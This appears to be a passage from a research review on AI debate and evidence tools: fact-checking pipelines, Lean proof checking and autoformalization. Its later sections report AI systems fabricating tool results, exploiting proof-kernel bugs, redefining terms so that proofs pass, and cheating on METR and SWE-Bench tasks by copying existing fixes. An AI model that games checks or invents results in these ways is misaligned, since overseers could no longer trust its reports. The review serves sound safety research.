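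This kind of debate differs from the one Irving and colleagues proposed. The prompt tells both agents to aim for consensus on an accurate answer, and neither gains anything by exposing the other's mistake. If both make the same mistake and score well, the exchange ends without going to the judge.

The scores do not make the evidence tool-confirmed in the sense used here, because a model assigns them. Even a correct faithfulness score can mislead, since an answer with four background statements that the documents support and a conclusion that they don't support scores 0.8 and passes. The relevance score can't show which side is right either, because "the claim is true" and "the claim is false" address the question equally well.

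### Finding the evidence and using it

If a system with better search gives better verdicts, the search may have found new evidence, or the judge may have read the same evidence differently. To distinguish these explanations, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the evidence from the document store to the final verdict. They used 193 Wikipedia-derived claims from the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 datasets and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset built from the work of professional fact-checkers. A single small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, made both the search decisions and the verdicts.

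The researchers ran the system on every claim twice. The first time, it searched only a small set of passages that human annotators had selected as evidence. The set for all the FEVER claims, for example, had 46 passages. The second time, it searched 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia or, for the AVeriTeC claims, 55 million passages from archived web pages.

With the tiny stores, a single search gave the judge all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. The table shows which stage the evidence reached in each case.

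| What happened to the evidence | Errors with tiny stores | Errors with full stores |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the software left it out of the judge's reading | 2 | 3 |
| The system failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had all of it, and the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
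| Total | 62 | 90 |

The columns are not fully comparable. For AVeriTeC claims in the full stores, "all of it" means only that the judge received a passage from every page the annotators cited, not necessarily the relevant one.

One of the 56 errors concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search retrieved a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and the judge correctly wrote that the claim was refuted, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule in the software changed the verdict to "not enough information".

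Automatic rules like this one caused many of the errors. For 33 claims, the final verdict was "not enough information" even though the judge had complete evidence that settled the matter. The judge declined to decide 15 of them, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. The most harmful rule required extra proof whenever a claim reported what somebody had said. It identified such claims by certain verbs, so it wrongly included "35% of revenue goes to states". It blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

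With the full stores, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. On AVeriTeC, a system that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%.

The drop on the Wikipedia claims came entirely from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information". The system was right on 49 of these with the tiny stores and only 14 with the full ones. On the 128 claims with evidence for or against them, it was right 101 times with either store. The tiny stores often held nothing about the subject, so the judge declined to decide. The full Wikipedia has pages on almost every subject, and the judge usually took a side after reading them. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether those pages justified the judge's new verdicts, so some of those labels could be wrong.

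More searching did not improve accuracy. The researchers also tested an agent that could choose its own search methods and make up to six searches for each claim. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% after a single search, a difference that may be due to chance. It called the model almost nine times per claim instead of about once. It often left out passages the judge needed, so the judge received complete evidence for 233 of 488 claims, compared with 309 after a single search.

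This agent had no opponent to suggest what to look for, so the result doesn't refute the design of Tool-MAD. But a gain of a few points calls for caution, because when the researchers repeated the single-search test with the tiny stores, the judge changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims even though it received exactly the same text for all of them.

### More roles or a larger model

A companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), removed search. It gave every system the same passages, usually eight, for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. The passages included all the evidence the annotators had written down, mixed with passages about other claims. The table shows how many verdicts were correct.

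| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 3,754 |
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 3,824 |
| The 9B judge asked five times, with a majority vote | 196 | 18,678 |
| A "Tribunal" of four roles, all played by the 9B model | 164 | 17,244 |

The Tribunal resembles a debate with verified quotations, except that the two sides don't reply to each other. An advocate and a challenger each propose findings for or against the claim and support them with quotations. Software checks that each quotation appears in the passage. An auditor reads the quotation without being told which side it is meant to support and decides what it establishes. A finding counts only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's. A fixed rule turns the accepted findings into a verdict, and a fourth role only writes the explanation.

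The Tribunal did worse than a single judge because it reached a verdict on only 166 claims. Those verdicts were right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the judge's, at 75%. A system that used the Tribunal's verdict when there was one, and the judge's when there wasn't, got 195 claims right, almost the same number as the vote of five, at a similar cost.

The larger judge also lost points by declining to decide. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and gave their sentence as eight months in jail. A passage described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted this evidence, as the annotators had, while the 27B judge answered that there was not enough information. The instructions required evidence for the whole claim, so the 27B judge's strict reading is reasonable. The researchers had developed those instructions with the 9B model,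 which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage.

The Tribunal's decisions depended largely on the auditor. Changing the model that proposed the quotations changed whether the result was right on 8% to 10% of the claims, about as much as asking one judge five times with the passages in a different order. Changing the size of the auditor changed whether the result was right on 19% or 20% of the claims. Adding debaters to produce better quotations may therefore help little if the same model still interprets them.

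One test left out all the annotated evidence and kept only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims and the Tribunal decided 38. Most of these verdicts were correct, so the models may have relied on memory or on passages that happened to be relevant.

At least one of these verdicts had no relevant evidence behind it. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the passages contained a note that a different statement came from "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted this note as evidence against the claim, perhaps because the number matched. The software confirmed that the quotation was genuine, the 9B auditor agreed that the claim came from a prank website, and the Tribunal ruled that the claim was refuted. With the 27B model as auditor, the Tribunal declined to decide.

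### The same facts, presented differently

People can also reach different verdicts on the same facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short detective stories that have known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the full story and were told to invent nothing. The human judges read only the debate and had no tool for checking it.

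The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Some versions kept returning to an early piece of information, and others were longer, used more jargon or contained logical fallacies. The researchers sometimes manipulated the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the side accusing the innocent suspect. The experiment used 68 debates based on four stories, and each of the 369 judges read one debate.

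On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Afterwards, about 30% of the judges correctly identified the side that had used manipulation. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the judges who did not identify it.

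Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger or clearer than it is. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it changed at least one of six AI judges' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the figure describes debates selected for their influence. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to the added argument and not just to the length.

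Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others. The truth may have been easier to see in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first.

A quotation tool would not have prevented the effect if the debaters followed their instructions, since every fact on both sides would have passed its check. It might still help judges focus on the right things. Of the judges who explained their decision, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't show that pointing judges to physical evidence would make them more accurate. The stories in which such evidence exposed the culprit may have been easier, or better judges may have noticed it more often.

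### A judge of code that can search

Search did help a judge in *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), though there was no debate. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the reasoning that another model had written while working on a programming task. Running the program isn't enough to grade the reasoning, because a program can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

The judge could search the web to check technical claims, such as what a library function does, before giving a score from 1 to 10. The researchers rescaled this score to between 0 and 1. The judge then rated how ambiguous the task was (a) and how well the reasoning dealt with the ambiguity (h), both from 0 to 1. If a was at least 0.4 and h was below 0.5, the software subtracted a(1 − 2h) from the score. For example, reasoning that confidently picked one meaning of a very ambiguous task, with a =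 0.8 and h = 0.25, would lose 0.4.

The table shows how often the judge scored a correct piece of reasoning above an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column gives results for an earlier method in which copies of the same model debate the reasoning.

| Task | With search | Without search | Debate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (CoderEval) | 69% | 65% | 48% |
| Changing code in large projects (SWE-bench) | 64% | 48% | 46% |
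| Summarising code | 71% | 63% | 61% |
| Detecting bugs | 72% | 67% | 49% |

Search made the largest difference on the SWE-bench tasks, although that result comes from only 21 correct and 90 incorrect examples. The comparison with debate is less informative because Li and colleagues had to convert the debate method's yes-or-no verdicts into scores, and the method lacked the other parts of their system.

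This judge received text from outside sources, whereas the judges in the oracle experiment received only a "yes" or "no" from another model. It also had no debaters trying to persuade it or draw its attention to true but irrelevant facts. Even so, with search it ranked the wrong reasoning higher in at least 28% of comparisons.

### What a retrieved page can prove

A retrieved page, like a verified quotation, proves only that a source contains a particular statement. That is enough when the debaters disagree about the terms of a contract or the recommendations in a manual, but not when they disagree about facts outside the source.

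One of the AVeriTeC claims was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economic output. The judge had three figures from the annotators: 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. A search tool could confirm that each source gives its figure, but not which figure is right. The disagreement didn't matter here because all three were less than half of 24%, and three judges correctly rejected the claim. The Tribunal didn't reject it, because one of its rules allowed a numerical comparison only if the claim stated a year.

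A claim's source can be useful evidence, but only if the page is about that claim. In the vegan case, the auditor accepted a note about an unrelated prank website. The judge in the first fact-checking study made the opposite mistake on four claims. It had evidence that each came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but answered that the passages contained no information about whether the event had happened.

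None of these experiments tested look-ups in the setting that seems most promising for them, an adversarial debate where both sides can respond to what the judge finds. The oracle experiment could be repeated with three changes. The oracle would return the sentence it relied on, so the judge could see when the text did not address the dispute. Each debater would then get one reply, which it could use to argue that a confirmed fact is irrelevant. The judge would also record a verdict before and after the look-up, to show how often the look-up corrected a wrong verdict and how often it made a right one wrong.

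## Formal proofs as evidence

A debater can support a mathematical claim, and many claims about programs, with a proof that software checks step by step, which is stronger evidence than a retrieved page. Programs for writing and checking such proofs are called proof assistants, and most of the recent work with AI uses one named Lean.

### How a proof assistant works

A Lean theorem has two parts, a statement in Lean's formal language and a proof. This one says that any natural number added to itself gives an even number:

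```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : (n + n) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

The first line is the claim that, for every natural number n, dividing n + n by 2 leaves a remainder of 0. The second line calls omega, a procedure that searches for proofs of simple facts about whole numbers. If omega finds a proof, it writes the proof out in basic logical steps, which Lean passes to the proof kernel. The kernel is a small program that accepts the proof only if every step follows Lean's rules.

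The judge doesn't have to trust the search. If a bug made omega write an invalid step, the kernel would reject it. The same goes for a proof by a language model, however strange its reasoning. An accepted proof also covers every n, including any that an opponent might choose, whereas a thousand passed tests only put a bound on how often the claim fails.

A proof that passes Lean's check can still rest on unproved assumptions. Lean lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof, and a debater who added the axiom 0 = 1 could prove anything. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, describes a strict policy that permits only three standard axioms. A debater can also write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean gives a warning but lets later theorems rely on the unproved one. The judge can check for both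 problems with a single command, which lists the axioms behind a theorem and shows whether any part of its proof uses "sorry".

Lean can check a long calculation in its kernel or run it as compiled code. Compiled code is faster, but the judge then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Kernels also have bugs. In July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both (Lean, 2026). Lean's developers fixed the kernel three days after the false disproof appeared.

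In September they fixed three more kernel bugs, which OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI. One of OpenAI's agents used one of the bugs to produce two different proofs of a contradiction, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports. Lean can also go wrong outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that Lean marked as correct because of a flaw in a function for cutting up text.

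These bugs are rare, and developers can fix each one permanently. But a debater trained to win has a reason to look for the next one. After the Collatz case, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, commented that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

### How much AI systems can prove

PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from an American university mathematics competition, written in Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EasyProver and reports that it solved 669 of them (over 99%), compared with 13% for a system from 2025. EasyProver uses a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Fable 5, with no extra training. The model can start copies of itself to work on parts of a proof, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. Some of the solutions may have been in the model's training data,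 but this doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

Lwin reports solving all 672 problems with Claude Opus 5, at an average of $4.72 each. These figures are the company's own and come from a single run.

Because such benchmarks have become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one, AEGIS, from programming exercises. A model writes a solution in Rust, software translates it into Lean, and another model writes statements about what the program does. EasyProver then tries to prove or refute each statement. It proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which are fuller descriptions of what the program must do.

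EasyProver left 943 statements unresolved and refuted none. The researchers had already removed statements that testing showed to be false, but some of the 943 may still be false.

A missing proof should therefore count much more heavily against a claim like those in PutnamBench than against one like those in AEGIS. If the judge is initially 50% confident in a claim and EasyProver finds no proof, that confidence should fall to about 0.4% for a PutnamBench-like problem, but only to 32% for an AEGIS-like statement. The AEGIS figure should be somewhat lower if some of the unproved statements are false, because EasyProver would then have proved more than 52.7% of the true ones.

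A proof about one of these programs is about its Lean translation, so it applies to the Rust version only if the two match. Ganguly and colleagues kept a program only if both versions gave the same output on every test they used, which is good evidence that they match but not a proof. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* similarly notes that a proof that a system is safe applies to a mathematical model of the system, not to the running machine.

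### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

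One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two used the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

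If a step in a proof has a wrong sign, Lean's kernel would reject a faithful translation of it. But an AI system that translates the step into Lean may correct the sign without reporting the change.

### When the theorem is not the claim

The kernel checks the formal statement, not the claim the debaters dispute. Suppose Alice claims her program sorts any list of numbers. She offers a Lean theorem stating that the program's output is in ascending order for every input list, and the kernel accepts her proof.

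Bob asks the judge to run the program on the list 3, 1, 2, and it outputs an empty list. An empty list counts as ascending because no two of its entries are in the wrong order, so Alice's theorem is true. But the program has discarded the numbers instead of sorting them. Her specification, the precise statement of what the program should do, left out the condition that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Bob can show this with one run, without either him or the judge reading the proof.

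A translation can also go wrong by changing the order of two phrases. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 including both endpoints, attains its maximum. This means there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the translation puts "for every y" before "there is an x", x can be different for each y. The statement is then trivially true of any function, because x can be the same point as y.

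An opponent could test this version on f(x) = x, defined only for numbers strictly between 0 and 1. This function has no maximum, because for any number in that range there is a larger one still below 1. The mistranslated conclusion holds anyway, so it can't mean that the function attains its maximum.

Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Natural numbers in Lean can't be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0, and the familiar rule (a − b) + b = a fails for a = 3 and b = 5. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, attributes 103 of its recorded translation mistakes, or 35%, to details of how Lean represents numbers and operations.

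Software can find some of these problems. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes searching for values that satisfy a formal statement's assumptions but not its conclusion. Other tools look for assumptions that cannot all be true, such as a number being both above 5 and below 3, because any conclusion follows from them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested both kinds of checker on Lean benchmarks and notes that finding many defects still requires someone to understand what the statement means. Neither kind would find anything in the sorting example, because Alice's theorem is true and its assumptions can all be true together.

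### A correct proof of a different argument

Even when the theorem is the right one, the Lean proof may not match the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

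This Lean proof settles whether the theorem is true, but if the debaters are arguing about whether the written proof is sound, it could mislead the judge into accepting a false step.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Another bound has a different formula and a different proof in the Lean version. The researchers claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong.

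According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

### How often translation fails

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary statements into formal ones. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it, but it may still differ in meaning from the original. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. With their own agent, which could use tools such as Lean's error messages, 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning, so about a third of the translations that compiled failed the meaning check.

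A translation passed only if two language models both rated it faithful. This check matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of a random sample. It was more likely to reject a good translation than to accept a bad one, so the 57.7% figure is probably somewhat too low. Lean's error messages helped the agent write more statements that compiled, but nearly half of those extra statements failed the faithfulness check.

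A smaller test in *The Faithfulness Gap* found changes of meaning in 19% of translations of graduate-level statements.

The error rate also depends on whether the original is correct. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs one step at a time. Experts judged the system unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%), but on 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes didn't fit. The software was instructed to preserve the student's meaning, mistakes included, but Lean wouldn't compile the step as written, so the software revised it until it compiled, which removed the mistake.

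This pattern is a problem for debate because the incorrect steps are the ones an honest critic will dispute. If Bob correctly objects to a step and the software repairs it during translation, the kernel will accept the repaired step and Bob will appear to be wrong. A judge could reduce this risk by treating a failure to compile as a reason to examine the original step, instead of rerunning the translation.

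A fully reliable translator may never exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a method that works for all texts, but leaves open how often a good system will make mistakes on short, clear statements.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) used Lean to check answers to 187 simple logic questions. Lean's results matched the expected answers for 99.0% of the 105 claims that followed from the given facts, but for only 71.7% of all the questions, which leaves about 30 matches among the other 82. This is probably because failing to derive a claim from the facts does not prove that the claim is false.

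### Votes that propose and proofs that decide

Proof checking can also supply rewards for training. In RLVR, an automatic checker rewards a model for correct answers, but it usually needs the right answer in advance. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known answer with a vote and a Lean proof. The model tries each problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Another part of the system translates the problem into Lean and tries to prove that the candidate is right.

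Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and answers 12 in five attempts, 10 in two and 7 in one. The system checks only the answer 12. If it finds a proof that Lean accepts, the five attempts that gave 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

If no proof is found, the system lowers the reward for 12 and raises it for the less common answers, especially those that agree with each other. Rewarding 12 would risk teaching the model a popular mistake, and giving every attempt the same reward would teach it nothing. If the setting that controls the size of the penalty is 1, each attempt that gave 12 gets about −0.23, each that gave 10 gets 0.49, and the one that gave 7 gets 0.18. The eight rewards add up to zero.

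Chen and colleagues tested this on three fairly small models. They report that it worked better than other methods that don't use known answers and, when they scored the model's first attempt, about as well as training on the right answers.

However, the fallback can push the model towards wrong answers, because the answer 12 may be correct even if the system failed to translate the problem or find a proof. An unfaithful translation could also let a wrong answer earn the full reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a faithful translation, but they expect translation problems mainly to prevent proofs. A faulty statement can also be easier to prove than the right one, as in Alice's sorting theorem.

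### Checking that the statement has not changed

A system searching for a proof may cheat by changing what the statement means. Lwin gives an example with Lean's term IsGreatest. Normally, 5 is the greatest element of a set if it is in the set and nothing in the set is larger. If a prover redefines the term to require only that the number be in the set, it can prove that 5 is the greatest element of {3, 5, 9} without changing the wording of the theorem.

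To prevent this, the judge can keep its own trusted copy of the statement and use a tool to compare the submitted theorem and its definitions with that copy. Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. EasyProver accepts a proof only if it passes Comparator, leaves no gaps and uses only permitted axioms. Lean (2026) reports that a kernel bug a researcher found with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 didn't affect Comparator. But a separate bug that Lean's developers fixed six days later could get past it.

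Rules about axioms can change a system's score. Claude Code with Opus 5 succeeded on all 100 software tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but on only 89 under Lwin's stricter policy. Some of the existing code the proofs used contained unproved gaps or depended on the compiler being correct.

These tools check that a proof establishes the statement the prover was given, but they don't check that the statement describes the intended problem. In AEGIS, a separate model writes each statement before the prover sees it, so the prover can't substitute an easier one. That model can still misinterpret the programming exercise and write the wrong statement.

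### What debaters would still argue about

No published debate experiment appears to have given the judge a proof kernel. The studies in this section have a prover and a checker, and some have a reviewer, but none has two debaters trying to convince a judge.

If both debaters agree on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof, one can try to prove it and the other its negation. Barring a bug or a contradiction in Lean's rules, the kernel will accept at most one of the two proofs. Once it accepts one, an opponent adds nothing to the check, as with any certificate. But the judge may get neither proof, as with the 943 unresolved statements in AEGIS, and would then have to weigh ordinary arguments.

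The debaters could also argue about whether the formal statement captures the original claim. *FaithSieve* (2026) gives a language model a checklist for this, covering whether the translation keeps the original's objects, order of quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"), direction of implication and assumptions. A critic could work through the same list and show the judge a case where the formal statement is true and the original sentence false, or the reverse. One such case shows that the translation is wrong. If the critic finds none, the translation may still be wrong, particularly when it concerns abstract objects that are hard to test.

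Much can remain in dispute after a formal check, as *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) shows. The paper analysed how often each of 14 types of deck beat the others in Pokémon Trading Card Game tournaments. A Python program computed a candidate Nash equilibrium, meaning here a mix of decks that no single deck can beat on average. Nobody has to trust that program, because Lean then checked each of the 14 decks against the mix, using exact fractions. The most popular deck, Dragapult, made up 15.5% of the field but was not in the equilibrium.

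The main results rely on compiled code, so they depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The win rates also come from a limited number of games. When Ramos and Soria varied them within their margins of error 10,000 times, Dragapult stayed out of the equilibrium in 77.9% of the runs, but the exact set of decks in the original equilibrium reappeared in only 2.1%. A debater defending Dragapult could accept the Lean proof and still argue that the data are too uncertain, or that players in a long tournament value consistency, which the single-match model leaves out.

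## When the tool's answer is wrong, invented or beside the point

Most tools a judge would use are less reliable than a proof kernel. The judge may see a result that no tool produced, or a real result from a faulty test. A tool can also work correctly without settling the disputed question, as when a kernel verifies a mistranslated theorem. Researchers have measured how often these failures happen with real models and benchmarks, but none of the measurements below come from debates.

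### Runs that never happened

In 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to do so. Gurram (2026) measured this behaviour in 13 models in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather or managing a calendar. The share of runs in which a model reported a tool's result without calling any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These are minimum figures, because Gurram's automatic rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged.

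The software around the models was partly responsible. The commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of these they wrote a request for a tool and a final answer in the same message. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run without executing the request. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. Most of the models are also fairly old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

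People didn't reliably notice invented results. Three annotators, who had descriptions of the tasks but not the correct results, labelled 100 answers and all agreed on 91. Gurram could check 85 of the answers against the tools' true output. The annotators' majority verdict differed from this check in 18 cases, and on closer review the true output didn't support the annotators in any of them. In eight of the 18, the model had called no tool and had described a plausible result.

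A judge can expose invented tool output by running the tool independently, or by reading a log that comes directly from the tool rather than the debater and will be empty if the run never happened.

A genuine log may still record the wrong call. Gurram secretly changed one detail in a model's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester, and let the model continue. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where the altered call worked without an error, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for a model to notice the mistake and repeat the call correctly. A panel of three AI judges, who compared the answers with the task descriptions, detected a rise of only 2.5 points. The debaters and the judge should therefore agree on the exact inputs before a run, so the judge can compare them with the logged call.

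Even the right call can return incomplete data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, set up tool failures in 2,100 runs by four AI agents. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of the runs. The rate was 15.3% for permission errors, where the agents usually admitted that they had no answer, and 38.3% for plausible but incomplete results. In one case, an agent added up only half of the rows but reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the right total was $48,750.

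In that case the tool did return those rows, and the agent added them up correctly. If the fault persists, a judge who repeats the query will also get $32,000. Kaynar and colleagues had a second model and checking software compare the agents' figures with the tools' output. This cut invented answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data were incomplete, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. A separate count of the rows in the table could reveal the problem, but only if someone thinks to ask for it.

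Asking a model whether an answer looks invented works badly. In an early version of the same system, a model rejected 118 answers because they looked invented. Of these, 39 were correct and 46 were wrong.

### Tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

Judges often treat a failed test as proof that a program is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests that decide whether a model's fix counts as correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

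They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't ask for, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description, for example, covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

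The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed, even though engineers had already screened the set to remove such problems.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while engineers counted 249. OpenAI's estimate is between the two, at about 30%. A private audit of the whole benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The audit's figures may be lower partly because OpenAI used a broader definition, which also counted tests that were too easy to pass.

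Those easy tests create a different problem for a judge, because incomplete fixes can pass them. The agents and researcher found them in 4.1% of the tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have written incomplete fixes that passed easy tests, or it may have guessed or remembered requirements that the descriptions left out.

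Repeating a faulty test usually gives the same wrong result. Some failures disappear on a second run because a test can fail on one operating system or version of Python and pass on another, and the debaters can prevent this by fixing the versions beforehand. For other wrong results, a judge needs a different check. The debater whose program failed could show that the test checks for something the task didn't include, and the opponent of a program that passed could propose another input. Both remedies depend on someone deciding what the task requires, and even engineers trained to review SWE-Bench Pro sometimes disagreed.

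### Passing the check without doing the task

Even when the tests are sound, a model may pass them without doing the intended work. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it half of the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

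The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each row uses the same runs and outputs. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The usual rule may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

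The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), the AI coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

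If the 63% is right, looked-up fixes made up about 55 of the original 87 points. But the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could solve most of those problems without looking up the answer. A run with a copied solution therefore doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem itself.

A judge's best safeguard is to rerun the work in a clean environment that contains neither the answer nor the hidden tests. The judge should also decide before the run which methods are allowed and how to count a violation, since each debater will otherwise argue for the rule that suits it. Even with both measures, the judge still has to detect cheating. If METR missed some cases, its usual method counted them as successes. METR also notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two honest evaluators might get different rates.

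### Sources that someone planted or altered

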